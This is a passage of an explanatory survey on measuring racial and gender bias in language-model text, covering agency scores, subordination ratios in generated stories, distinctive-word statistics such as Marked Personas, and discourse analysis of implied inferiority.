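Texts about Black people were less agentic than texts about White people in all nine comparisons, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Texts about Hispanic people scored below those about White people in eight comparisons, and texts about Asian people did so in six. Texts about Asian people had the highest score of any group in three.

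Within every racial group, men scored higher than women in every test. Black women had the lowest score of the eight race and gender groups in five of the nine tests, and Hispanic women did in the other four. Some of these margins are tiny. Black women scored 35.6% and Hispanic women 35.8% in ChatGPT's biographies, so their order there means little. The gap between Black women (30%) and White men (44%) in Llama 3's professor reviews is much larger.

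Wan and Chang found no human-written texts with racial information to use as a baseline, so they couldn't test whether the models exaggerated a racial gap in human writing. For gender, they concluded that models were more biased than people. Their biography figures support this only for Mistral, whose gap between men and women was slightly larger than the one in human-written biographies.

Asking the models to avoid bias in language agency had inconsistent effects. In Llama 3's professor reviews, the agentic share for Black people rose from 33% to 55%, the highest of any group. In ChatGPT's reference letters, the share for Asian people fell from 55% to 47%, while the other groups were all at about 54%. The instruction created a racial gap in ChatGPT's letters, where there had been almost none.

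The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures describe older systems. Later work on reference letters has concentrated on gender. Three experiments with ChatGPT-3.5 in *What’s in a Name?* found more communal language in letters for female names, but no consistent advantage in agentic language for male names. It would be a mistake to treat the two kinds of language as opposites, because a letter can contain plenty of both. In 2026, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* examined letters for trainee surgeons and left race to future research.

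### Who gets the weaker role

Wan and Chang specified a person's group and measured how models described that person. Shieh and colleagues instead specified the roles in a story and recorded which groups the models put in them. *Nature Communications* published a version of their study in 2026, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

Between August and November 2023, the researchers collected 500,000 short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The stories covered 50 situations at school, at work and in personal relationships. Each situation had one prompt with no power difference, such as one about an American student who excels in science, and another with a dominant and a subordinate character, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. No prompt mentioned race or gender.

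The researchers inferred race from first names, mainly using Florida voter records. About 72% of the Marias in those records are Hispanic, so each Maria in a story counted as 0.72 of a Hispanic character. This avoids forcing every name into a single group, but the study still measures the racial associations of names, so a Black character called Michael would count mostly as White.

They then calculated a *subordination ratio* for each group:

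subordination ratio = P(group | subordinate role) / P(group | dominant role)

If 6% of subordinate characters and 2% of dominant ones are Hispanic, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the group is equally common in both roles, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more common in the dominant role. The same calculation works for a single name:

| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio | Dominant at work | Subordinate at work |
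|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 | 333 | 4,087 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 | 0 | 186 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5 | 1 | 154 |
| Priya | 52 | 21 | 0.4 | 0 | 490 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 | – | 0 | 46 |

*Number of characters in all five models' stories, from Shieh and colleagues. The ratios are for students.*

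Maria was the struggling student in 18% of 75,000 stories about a star student helping a struggling one. In the same number of school stories without a difference in power, she appeared only 550 times. Maria appeared mostly when the prompt called for someone who needed help. In one of Claude 2.0's stories, she has just moved from Mexico and is failing Spanish, her native language, until John tutors her.

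Shieh and colleagues calculated ratios for Asian, Black, Hispanic, and Middle Eastern or North African men and women, separately for each model and setting. The group was more common in the subordinate role in 104 of 120 cases, compared with 1 of 30 cases for White characters. There were a few exceptions, such as Amari, a mostly Black name that PaLM 2 gave to more than a thousand star students.

The size of the ratios needs more caution, because a very large ratio is possible only when hardly any members of the group appear in the dominant role. Hispanic boys in Claude 2.0's school stories had a ratio of about 1,309. If the stories had 1,300 struggling students and one star student, the ratio would be 1,300, but a second star student would halve it. The raw counts show more clearly how common the struggling students are and how rare the stars are.

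#### The word "American"

The prompts may have produced part of the gap, because they described the dominant character as American and left the other character's nationality open. A model might then make the other character a foreigner for contrast. This explanation fits Juan and Ahmed better than Jamal, whose name suggests a Black American. Even for Juan, treating the name as foreign would still be a stereotype, since many Americans have it.

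Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, tested the effect of the word "American" in the prompts. They first searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a foreign nationality or background. In stories with unequal roles, 8,919 of these references described the subordinate character and 145 described the dominant one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. The prompts partly caused this gap because they made the dominant character American, so that character could have a foreign background only in addition, such as through an Italian grandmother.

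The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Nano write 292,500 stories in which the dominant character came from one of 195 countries. The subordinate character had a different nationality in 1.4% of stories with a dominant character from the United States, but in only about 0.05% of the others. The contrast between a capable native and a needy foreigner was thus largely specific to American settings, which suggests that the model was not simply making the weaker character foreign for contrast.

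Nguyen and colleagues compare the 1.4% with 1.8% in the older stories and conclude that changing the model made little difference. But half of the older stories had no subordinate role, and the rate among the rest is 3.6%, so the newer model may have improved considerably. The wording also changed, from "American" to "from the United States", so it is hard to attribute the drop to the model alone.

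### Who solves the problem

A character who starts in a weak position may still take charge later. Researchers can capture this by recording who resolves the story's central problem. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* for 594 stories about everyday life written by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1. They had Claude Opus 5.5 classify each story by whether the solution came from the protagonist, mainly from someone else, or equally from both.

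Older protagonists solved the problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that chance could explain. Almost all of the difference came from Llama's stories, where the rates were 33% and 64%. The rates for the two age groups were nearly the same in stories by Gemini and GPT-5.

The study also recorded who received help. In GPT-5's stories, younger people helped 76% of the older protagonists, while older people helped 48% of the younger ones. Yet older and younger protagonists were about equally likely to solve the problem themselves. Help therefore did not reliably reduce agency, but it did when the helper took over the decision, as in a Gemini story where a daughter renovates her father's house and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad."

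The study did not compare racial groups, but its question would suit the stories about Maria and John. It would distinguish stories in which Maria works out her own way to pass from those in which she succeeds because of John. One weakness of the study is that a single model coded its stories, and the researchers left checks against human judgments to future work.

### Whether low agency means low status

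Care work shows why agency and status can come apart. Wan and Chang's instructions to annotators defined communal language as "more social or service-oriented", so people whose work consists of helping others will tend to have low agency scores. The classifier's results for human-written biographies confirm this:

| Occupation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 76.8% | 72.1% |
| Rapper | 75.2% | 70.9% |
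| Physician | 70.1% | 67.7% |
| Pastor | 59.8% | 44.0% |
| Psychologist | 57.3% | 53.5% |
| Nurse | 50.3% | 46.6% |

*Average share of agentic sentences in human-written biographies, from Wan and Chang.*

Comparing agency scores across occupations reveals little about status. The scores can place rappers above physicians and psychologists near the bottom, but few people would rank their standing that way. A pastor may lead a large congregation and still score low because the biography emphasises service. Comparing biographies of a Black nurse and a White nurse is more informative, because a difference in their scores can't come from the nature of nursing.

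The two main studies in this section would classify the same act of care differently. Shieh and colleagues count a doctor who saves a patient as dominant, whereas Wan and Chang define looking after someone as communal. In another of Claude 2.0's stories, a social worker named Sara arranges free food and a payment plan with the power company for Jamal, an unemployed father, and tells him, "Helping people is my calling." Her words are communal, but she has the contacts and makes the decisions, and he can only thank her. A nurse who carries out a doctor's orders also helps people but lacks Sara's control over what happens. Measuring power alongside agency would distinguish these cases.

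A high agency score doesn't always mean a favorable portrayal. *The blame game* (2023) studied blame on social media with a lexicon that counts verbs such as "attack" as high-agency and "need" and "doubt" as low-agency. A model that portrayed Black men as violent criminals could therefore give them high agency scores. Measuring regard would reveal the negative portrayal, which is a good reason to report the two measures together.

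Collective achievement is harder to score than individual achievement. Suppose a story tells how Rosa and her neighbours forced the city to reopen a clinic. A verb-based program would score Rosa as acting only if it identified her as part of the group that acted. If the sentence began "The neighbours forced the city", she might receive no score. A sentence classifier might label the cooperation communal, even though the neighbours set a goal and defeated a more powerful opponent.

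Treating collective success as low agency would assume that real achievers act alone. That assumption is questionable in any culture, and it matters for Brazilian research that contrasts collective with individual storylines. It would be fairer to judge agency by whether the characters chose their goal and had a say in how to reach it. A difference between groups could still be a stereotype. If Black characters succeeded only as members of a community while White characters also founded companies and made discoveries, Black characters would have a narrower range of achievements, however admirable each one was.

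## Words that set one group's descriptions apart

Researchers choose to measure prestige, regard and agency before they look at the texts. A model may also describe a group differently in ways that nobody thought to measure. For example, it might mention heritage in half of its profiles of Mexican Americans and none of its profiles of White people. Researchers can find such differences by comparing how often each word appears in two sets of texts and listing the words that are much more common in one set.

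### Markedness

Linguists call the plural "dogs" *marked* because it has an ending that the singular lacks. By extension, a *marked group* is one whose identity a text names or stresses, while the default group's identity goes unmentioned. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) illustrates this with two photo captions, "a little girl in a pink dress" and "an Asian girl in a pink dress". The first girl is white, which the caption writer apparently thought too obvious to mention.

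The researchers also counted racial labels before "woman" and "man" in 20 billion words of online news, mostly from American sources. "Black" came before "woman" in 1.6% of cases and "white" in about 0.5%, although the United States has several times as many White people as Black people. "Asian" came before "woman" almost three times as often as before "man".

Naming someone's race can be reasonable, as in an article about a country's first Black president. Markedness becomes a concern when a writer names race for some groups and not others. A model might describe one chef by her cooking and another by how her cooking honours her ancestors. Both descriptions are positive, but only the second makes the chef's identity the subject.

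### The Marked Personas method

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used this idea to measure stereotypes. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-portraits covering 15 combinations of race and gender, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They treated White people and men as the unmarked groups and searched for words that distinguished the other groups' texts from the texts about these two. For example, a word counted as distinctive of Black women only if it was significantly more common in texts about them than in texts about White people, and also more common than in texts about men.

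Suppose a model uses "resilient" 40 times in 10,000 words about group A and 8 times in 10,000 words about group B. The *odds* of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words, so they are 40/9,960 for group A and 8/9,992 for group B. The odds for group A are about five times those for group B, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, the *log-odds difference*, is 1.61.

Like lift, this score ignores the amount of evidence, so 5 uses against 1 would also give 1.61. With 5 uses against 0, the score would be infinite. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a weighted version that Monroe and colleagues had published in 2008. It adds the same imaginary text, called the *prior*, to both groups:

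δ = ln[(*a* + *p*) / (*A* + *P* − *a* − *p*)] − ln[(*b* + *p*) / (*B* + *P* − *b* − *p*)]

Here *a* and *b* are the word's counts in the two groups, and *A* and *B* are the groups' total numbers of words. The prior contains *P* words, and *p* of them are the word in question. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ / √(1/(*a* + *p*) + 1/(*b* + *p*))

Cheng and colleagues kept words with a z-score above 1.96. The table shows the effect of a 1,000-word prior in which each word is as common as in the two groups combined:

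| Word | Uses in A | Uses in B | Difference before the prior | Difference after the prior | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Resilient" | 40 | 8 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| A rarer word | 5 | 1 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| A word missing from B | 5 | 0 | Infinite | 3.04 | 1.5 |

*Invented counts, with 10,000 words of text about each group.*

The prior makes the third score finite, and the z-score separates "resilient" from the two words with too little evidence. A larger prior shrinks the estimated differences between the groups. With a prior of 10,000 words instead of 1,000, the difference for "resilient" would fall to 0.69 and its z-score to 3.2.

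Researchers also disagree about what the prior should contain. Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025), a study of gender, mixed generated text with general English because this gave more informative words. It also compared men and women within each occupation, so that words associated with a job wouldn't be mistaken for words associated with a gender.

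A z-score above 1.96 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a researcher tests 2,000 words, about 50 will exceed that threshold in a given direction by chance. The formula also treats every use of a word as independent, but forty uses of "resilient" could come from eight texts that each repeat it five times, so it is worth reporting how many texts contain the word. Cheng and colleagues checked their lists with two other methods and found many of the same words.

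#### The words that GPT-4 used

| Group | Some of the distinctive words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles |
| Black | strength, community, powerful, resilience, crown |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, silky, delicate, heritage |
| Latino | vibrant, heritage, family, passionate, proud |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, culture |

*From GPT-4's self-portraits, as Cheng and colleagues analysed them.*

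Many of the distinctive words describe appearance, as expected in a self-portrait. Portraits of White people have distinctive words too, partly because the prompts also named their race. But words about culture, pride and strength appear only in the other groups' lists. "Resilient" and "resilience" occur mainly in portraits of Black women and other women of colour. The distinctive words are neutral or positive, so a sentiment score would not have revealed this pattern.

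Telling a model to imagine being a Black woman makes race the topic, and people given the same prompt might respond as the models do. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the portraits with answers that Black and White Americans had given to the same prompt. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the people did. However, the lists were a poor guide to stereotyping, because GPT-3.5 used words from the Black list, such as "tall" and "athletic", more often in its White portraits than in its Black ones. The lists also omit themes such as resilience, so the comparison doesn't show whether people wrote about those themes less than the models did.

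### Praise that limits a person

Here are two invented descriptions of surgeons:

> Monique is a resilient surgeon who overcame a hard childhood and inspires everyone around her.

> Helen is a precise surgeon who developed a safer way to repair heart valves.

Both women have the same prestigious job, and both descriptions are admiring. But Monique's focuses on the hardship she has endured, while Helen's focuses on her abilities, which would give a hospital looking for a surgeon a reason to call her. If a model regularly described Black surgeons like Monique and White surgeons like Helen, its praise would leave out the Black surgeons' skill.

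Cheng and colleagues add that praising people for their resilience can make their hardship seem normal. They cite research linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" with psychological distress. That research concerns the ideal in society, and nobody has shown that a model's stories have the same effect.

Attempts to counter a stereotype can also set a group apart. In GPT-3.5's portraits, "independent" was distinctive only of women, and "leader" and "powerful" only of Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that efforts to reduce bias caused this. Calling only women independent suggests that independence is worth mentioning in women because it is assumed in men.

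#### Praise instead of advice

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) found a similar pattern in comments on schoolwork. They gave four models the same 600 essays by eighth-grade students and asked for comments to help each student revise. Some prompts added a label, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White."

The essays were the same under each label, so the students needed the same advice, but the models' word choices differed. With the Black label, the models used "great", "powerful" and "experience" more often than with the White label, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. One comment began, "Your personal story is powerful!" The models more often asked White students for evidence and a clearer argument. For Hispanic students, the distinctive words included "family", but also "English", "verb" and "vocabulary", as if the label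 implied trouble with the language.

The 20 most distinctive words for Black students made up about 1.0% of the content words when the prompt mentioned no race, 1.4% with the White label and 2.9% with the Black label. The researchers chose these words because they were more common with the Black label, so some gap between the two labels was inevitable. The small rise with the White label suggests that naming any race makes a model write more about identity.

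Part of the effect may come from the prompt, which asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs". A model could have taken the label as a hint about those needs. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The distinctive words also depended on the assignment. For the racial and gender labels, only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for an essay about community service and one about a rock formation on Mars, although many of the rest were near-synonyms. The study did not test whether students learned less from the comments.

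### Real experience and readers' wishes

Some of these differences may be accurate. Many Black Americans have faced discrimination, and a collection of life stories that never mentioned it would be misleading. Mickel and colleagues warn that reducing differences between groups can erase the historical context of inequality. A user who asks for a story about a Black woman may also want her race to matter in the story, since they chose to mention it.

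This is a good reason to include hardship in some stories, but not to leave out skill, since a surgeon who grew up poor still knows how to operate. It is an even weaker defence of the essay comments, because a student's race has no bearing on whether a claim needs more evidence. White people also experience poverty, illness and bereavement, so a model that makes only Black characters resilient isn't portraying real life accurately.

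Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* that models should not differentiate self-descriptions by race or gender alone, because there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions differ in that way. They could still differ, so a stronger test would collect self-descriptions from people in each group and run the same word comparison on the human and generated texts.

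None of these studies surveyed readers about what they wanted. The closest evidence is research cited by Tan and colleagues, which found that learners prefer feedback that shows knowledge of their own work, and a model can't get that knowledge from a racial label.

Lutz and colleagues also tested whether the prompt affects how distinctively a model describes a group. Five open models wrote self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. Texts about Hispanic and Middle Eastern people tended to have more distinctive words than those about other racial groups. Prompts that used a surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", produced less stereotyped text than prompts that named the group. Names may lead models to describe people more as individuals, but the text would also be less stereotyped if a model failed to connect the surname with a group. Tonneau and colleagues found that models often fail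 to infer race from a name.

### Finding phrases without a word list

A single word loses its context, so "overcome" could refer to an obstacle, an illness or an opponent. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Desimone and Alonso Alemany, 2026) therefore compares *n-grams*, sequences of *n* words. The method finds revealing phrases by comparing texts, so it doesn't need a list of suspect expressions.

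They tested it on disability, not race, using stories that Llama-3.3-70B wrote in Spanish. Matched prompts asked for a story about Ana, who has a work meeting and is either blind or wears glasses. The program reduced words to their dictionary forms and grouped phrases with the same main words, so that "faced obstacles" and "obstacles that she had faced" counted together. It then scored each group of phrases:

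score = ln[P(phrase | disability stories) / P(phrase | comparison stories)]

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. For "resilient" in the earlier example, it would be ln 5, or 1.61. The method has no prior, so the researchers excluded rare phrases. A single word had to appear at least 40 times, and a phrase with four main words at least 10 times. They also removed words that naturally belong to one group, such as "dyslexic", so the method still needs a list, though only of expressions to ignore.

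Finally, the program added up the scores in each three-sentence passage from the disability stories and ranked the passages so that experts could read the most distinctive ones. In one high-scoring passage, Ana shows that with determination and the right support, "anyone can overcome" obstacles, and her story becomes an inspiration. The phrase "anyone can overcome" scored 3.38. If the researchers used natural logarithms, it was about 29 times as common in the disability stories. In a low-scoring passage, Juan moves through a park in his wheelchair, enjoys the scenery and passes friends who are laughing together.

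The model could write about a disabled person's ordinary day, but phrases about overcoming and inspiring were much more typical of its disability stories. These phrases resemble the theme of resilience in the portraits of Black women, although the study can't show that the same phrases would distinguish racial groups. The study was a demonstration with one model, and its two example passages don't show how common each kind of passage was. Grouping phrases regardless of word order can also combine phrases with different meanings.

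### Starting from chosen words

A researcher with a specific suspicion can choose which words to compare in advance. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, did this with ClinicalBERT, an older model trained on hospital notes. It predicts a missing word in a sentence and does not write free text. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from real notes and compared the probabilities of words including "refused", "agitated" and "agreed". White men were the reference group.

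The model gave "refused" a lower probability for Black women than for White men. In the hospital notes, however, the word appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 7.8 times for White patients, so a model that copied the notes' racial pattern would have shown the opposite result. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings went in the opposite direction from the notes, and concludes that the model created most of the bias.

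That percentage is hard to verify because the paper lists only 17 significant findings. One concerns White women, and 13 of the other 16 contradict the published word frequencies, which supports the general direction of the claim. But the frequencies themselves are questionable. The paper reports "compliance" as more common in notes about Black patients in one place and in notes about White patients in another. The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of only about 2,100 words. Some of the contradictions also depend on tiny differences, such as 4.6 uses of "agitated" for Black patients against 4.4 for White patients.

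It is also unclear whether a lower probability of "refused" is bad for a patient. A doctor might think less of someone who refuses treatment, so avoiding the word could help the patient. Soetan interprets the result as a loss of agency because "requested", "agreed" and "declined" were also less probable for Black patients. This interpretation is plausible, but it depends on the pattern across several words. Choosing words in advance directly tests a suspicion, but it would not have uncovered an unexpected word such as "crown".

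### How alike a group's descriptions are

Besides finding the words that separate one group from another, researchers can measure how similar the texts about a single group are to one another. If every White character and every Black character were a cheerful engineer who liked hiking, neither group would have distinctive words, but the descriptions of both would be very uniform. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats such uniformity as a failure of fair representation. The uniformity can arise because a model leaves some groups out or describes their members through a few generalisations.

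Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, measured sameness in about 52,000 short texts that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. The prompts combined eight groups with 13 formats, such as a biography or a horror story. Another model converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers then compared every pair of texts with the same group and format:

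similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* and *v* are the two lists, treated as vectors. The formula multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If the similarity scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 59% of the time. The difference is modest, but the racial gaps also appeared with six other similarity measures. Markedness may contribute to these gaps, because texts that keep mentioning a character's heritage will resemble one another.

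Lutz and colleagues found that, in newer models, self-descriptions of Hispanic and Middle Eastern people varied less than those of other racial groups. Uniform descriptions could matter even if each one is flattering. Lee and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people who see a group as uniform become more confident in judging its individual members.

### Identifying the group after deleting direct cues

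A text can also reveal a person's group through what happens in it. To test this, researchers delete the direct cues and have a classifier guess the group from the rest. Cheng and colleagues removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender from the self-portraits, and their classifier still reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's texts. That figure may overstate the classifier's performance, because it compared one group with all the others. If a fifth of the texts are about Black people, always answering "not Black" is correct 80% of the time. The texts also still contained words such as "blonde" and "hijab", which reveal a group without implying that it is better or worse than others.

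Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, ran a similar test on stories and news reports that 12 models wrote in three languages about people in 18 occupations. They used a classifier to predict the main character's gender, before and after deleting names and words such as "she". They report the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen text about a woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen text about a man. Guessing would give 0.5.

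| Language | Type of text | Full text | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Story | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| English | News | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| French | Story | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| French | News | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| Chinese | Story | 0.994 | 0.674 |
| Chinese | News | 0.988 | 0.646 |

*How well a classifier identified the main character's gender, from Feng and colleagues.*

The French scores hardly fell because French adjectives change with gender, so "heureuse" (happy) still indicates a woman after "elle" (she) is deleted. The small drop doesn't mean that the French stories are more stereotyped. In English and Chinese, the classifier relied mostly on the deleted words, though it still did better than guessing without them.

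The remaining signal could come from differences in how the stories portray female and male characters. In one pair, for example, a girl who wants to be a lawyer holds a trial in her treehouse, while a boy holds his at school. The signal could also come from the jobs, because a classifier might guess that the main character of a story about a nurse is a woman. Comparing women and men within the same occupation would help separate these explanations.

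The same test would be harder to run for race. Deleting "Black" and a character's name is easy, but a researcher would also have to decide whether to delete mentions of a hairstyle, a church or a favourite dish. Such details could be obvious clues to the character's race, but deleting them could also remove the stereotypes that the test is meant to find.

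## Discourse analysis: finding inferiority that is implied

Word counts can show that "resilient" is more common in descriptions of one group than of another. They are less useful for a word such as "despite", because it appears in text on many subjects and its effect depends on the two things it connects. *Discourse analysis* is the close study of what texts suggest and how they relate to the society around them. An analyst reads whole sentences and stories and asks what a reader has to assume to make sense of them.

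### Two sentences about cleaners

Compare these invented sentences:

> Despite her modest background, Maria, a cleaner, is surprisingly articulate.

> Anna, a cleaner, is articulate.

Maria and Anna have the same job and receive the same compliment, so measures of prestige and regard might not distinguish between them. Their descriptions differ in the words around the compliment.

"Her modest background" carries a *presupposition*, a claim that is assumed instead of stated. Linguists test for presuppositions by turning the sentence into a question. "Is Maria articulate despite her modest background?" leaves open whether she is articulate but still presupposes that her background is modest.

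"Despite" marks a *concession*, which means that the first fact would normally make the second less likely. "Despite her modest background, Maria is articulate" therefore implies that people from modest backgrounds tend to speak badly. "Despite her expensive education, Maria is articulate" sounds odd because few readers expect good schools to make people less articulate. The implication is also hard to dispute. A reader who answers "That's not true" denies that Maria is articulate, and would have to interrupt and ask "Why *despite*?" to reject the idea about people from modest backgrounds.

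"Surprisingly" signals that someone expected otherwise, but not who or why. A reader might connect the surprise with Maria's background, her job or her name, which many Americans would take as Hispanic. Changing one element at a time helps to separate these possibilities:

| Sentence | What the reader has to suppose |
|---|---|
| Anna, a cleaner, is articulate. | Her way of speaking is worth mentioning |
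| Maria, a cleaner, is articulate. | The same |
| Maria, a cleaner, is surprisingly articulate. | Someone expected Maria to speak badly, for a reason left open |
| Maria, a cleaner, is articulate despite her modest background. | People from modest backgrounds tend to speak badly |
| Maria, who began learning English in May, is surprisingly articulate. | Beginners tend to speak a language badly |

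The last sentence is harmless because beginners do struggle. Even the plain sentence about Anna may be slightly condescending, since a profile of a judge would rarely mention that she is articulate. Such a suggestion is an *implicature*. It arises because the writer chose to mention something, and the writer can cancel it by adding "like most cleaners I know".

The original sentence about Maria therefore implies that people from modest backgrounds rank lower. It may also imply this about Hispanic people, depending on how the reader explains the surprise. To find out whether a model writes about the groups differently, a researcher could request many profiles of cleaners with matched prompts and compare how often the praise comes with a concession or an expression of surprise. Someone would still have to read each case, because some concessions, such as "Despite the rain, Maria arrived on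 time", imply nothing about her group.

A verb can also imply inferiority. In *Racial and ethnic bias in machine translation and AI-generated texts*, Rykowska reports that DeepL and Google Translate turned a Polish sentence meaning "Apaches eat chips" into "Apachen fressen Chips". *Fressen* describes how animals eat and is offensive when applied to people. Rykowska gives no matched sentence about another group, such as Bavarians, so the example can't show that the Apaches' ethnicity caused the choice of verb.

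### What discourse analysts look for

#### Kinds of praise

*Appraisal theory*, which the linguists Jim Martin and Peter White set out in 2005, sorts evaluations by what they concern. *Affect* covers feelings, *Judgement* covers people's character and behaviour, and *Appreciation* covers things. Gao and Feng, in *Deploying large language models for discourse studies*, summarise the five kinds of Judgement:

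| Kind of Judgement | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Normality | How special someone is |
| Capacity | How capable someone is |
| Tenacity | How resolute someone is |
| Veracity | How truthful someone is |
| Propriety | How ethical someone is |

These categories capture a difference that regard does not measure. The invented descriptions of two surgeons were both positive, but Monique was praised for tenacity ("resilient") and Helen for capacity ("precise"). If a model regularly praised Black surgeons for tenacity and white surgeons for capacity, an analyst could count the two kinds of praise.

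#### Us and them

Teun van Dijk helped found critical discourse analysis, which studies how language sustains power. He described a pattern of *positive self-presentation* and *negative other-presentation*, in which people emphasise their own group's virtues and outsiders' faults, and play down their own group's faults and outsiders' virtues. In "I have nothing against immigrants, but...", the speaker protects their own image before criticising immigrants. The sentence about Maria reverses this order by putting the praise last, and the writer seems generous while passing on a low opinion of people like her.

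When a language model writes "we", it is unclear who the word refers to. Gillings, Kohn and Mautner (2024), in *The rise of large language models*, point out that an analyst of newspapers can consider each paper's politics, owner and writers. They compare a collection of newspapers to labelled items in a storage cupboard, and a model's output to something from a food blender. An analyst therefore can't use an author's interests to explain a model's sentence. But "despite" signals the same expectation whoever or whatever wrote it. The missing author matters more for irony, which readers recognise partly by guessing what the writer meant.

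#### Roles and omissions

In his work on *social actors*, Theo van Leeuwen examines which people appear in a text and in what role. "The hotel dismissed Maria" names who was responsible, while "Maria lost her job" leaves the hotel out. "Mrs Hall gave Maria a chance" makes Maria the recipient of someone else's action. A text can also identify one person by what she does ("a surgeon") and another by what she is ("a Hispanic woman"), or show one as an individual and the other as part of a group.

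Agency scores capture some of these differences, but they can't measure what a text omits. Comparing texts reveals these omissions. If profiles of Anna mention her training and plans while profiles of Maria mention only where her parents came from, the profiles give a poorer account of Maria even if no sentence about her is negative.

#### Generic claims and exceptions

*How stereotypes are shared through language*, a review by Beukeboom and Burgers (2019), defines a linguistic bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" that reflects beliefs about a social category.

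*Generic* claims spread stereotypes particularly well because they tolerate exceptions. A single boy who doesn't play with trucks refutes "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". In one experiment that Beukeboom and Burgers describe, researchers told some parents that Zarpies, an invented people, were very distinct from other groups. These parents used more generic statements when they talked to their children about Zarpies.

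People can also mention an exception to a stereotype without giving up the stereotype. "Female surgeon" places a woman in a special subtype, which leaves intact the idea that surgeons are men. Calling Maria "surprisingly articulate" similarly treats her as an exception. Irony may also help preserve stereotypes. In three experiments summarised in Metaphor Lab's *Paper on Irony Bias in Communication Research*, people found irony more appropriate for information that contradicted a stereotype than for information that fitted it. A model that gives minority characters unexpected talents may therefore still reinforce the stereotype, depending on how it describes those talents.

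The choice of topic matters as well as the wording. Beukeboom and Burgers cite studies of American football and basketball in which television announcers stressed Black players' athleticism and white players' intelligence and character. Each comment might have been accurate, but together they gave viewers different impressions of Black and white players.

### Abstract and concrete wording

The *linguistic intergroup bias*, a hypothesis that Anne Maass and colleagues proposed in 1989, concerns how people describe the same behaviour in their own group and in others. Suppose that the writer belongs to Anna's group and not to Maria's:

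| Behaviour | Anna | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "Anna is generous" (abstract) | "Maria lent a neighbour $20" (concrete) |
| Bad | "Anna snapped at a colleague" (concrete) | "Maria is bad-tempered" (abstract) |

*Invented examples of the four predictions.*

An abstract word such as "generous" describes a lasting trait, while a concrete description reports one event. The bias makes Anna's virtues and Maria's faults seem permanent, and Anna's faults and Maria's virtues seem like isolated incidents. *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias* (2023) adapts the idea for English tweets. It measures how much detail a tweet contains and the writer's attitude towards the person discussed. These are broader concepts than abstractness and social desirability.

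A language model has no ethnic group, but researchers could test whether it describes white characters the way people describe their own group. This test would miss the condescension in the original pair of sentences because both women get the abstract compliment "is articulate".

Concrete praise can also be stronger than abstract praise. Helen "developed a safer way to repair heart valves", a single achievement that is much better evidence of skill than Monique's general resilience. Abstractness is therefore informative only when the texts describe comparable behaviour.

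Gender complicates the measure further. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) combined people's ratings of nearly 40,000 words and 63,000 phrases with the gender associations of each term in 12 language models. Terms with more masculine associations tended to be more abstract. Texts about men and women could therefore differ in abstractness for reasons unrelated to which group is favoured. The finding doesn't test the intergroup bias itself, because it concerns vocabulary rather than how models describe good and bad behaviour.

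### Stories about Black and white women

Early language models often stated a ranking outright. In 2022, GPT-3 generated the claim that white people had a more developed cognitive system than Black people, after a prompt that some people are more intelligent than others, with white people as the example. When asked about jobs, it contrasted a man of colour working as a security guard with a white doctor. The prompts practically requested a comparison, and each ran only once, but the ranking was clear without interpretation. Post-training has since made such statements rare, so analysts have more need to study what stories imply.

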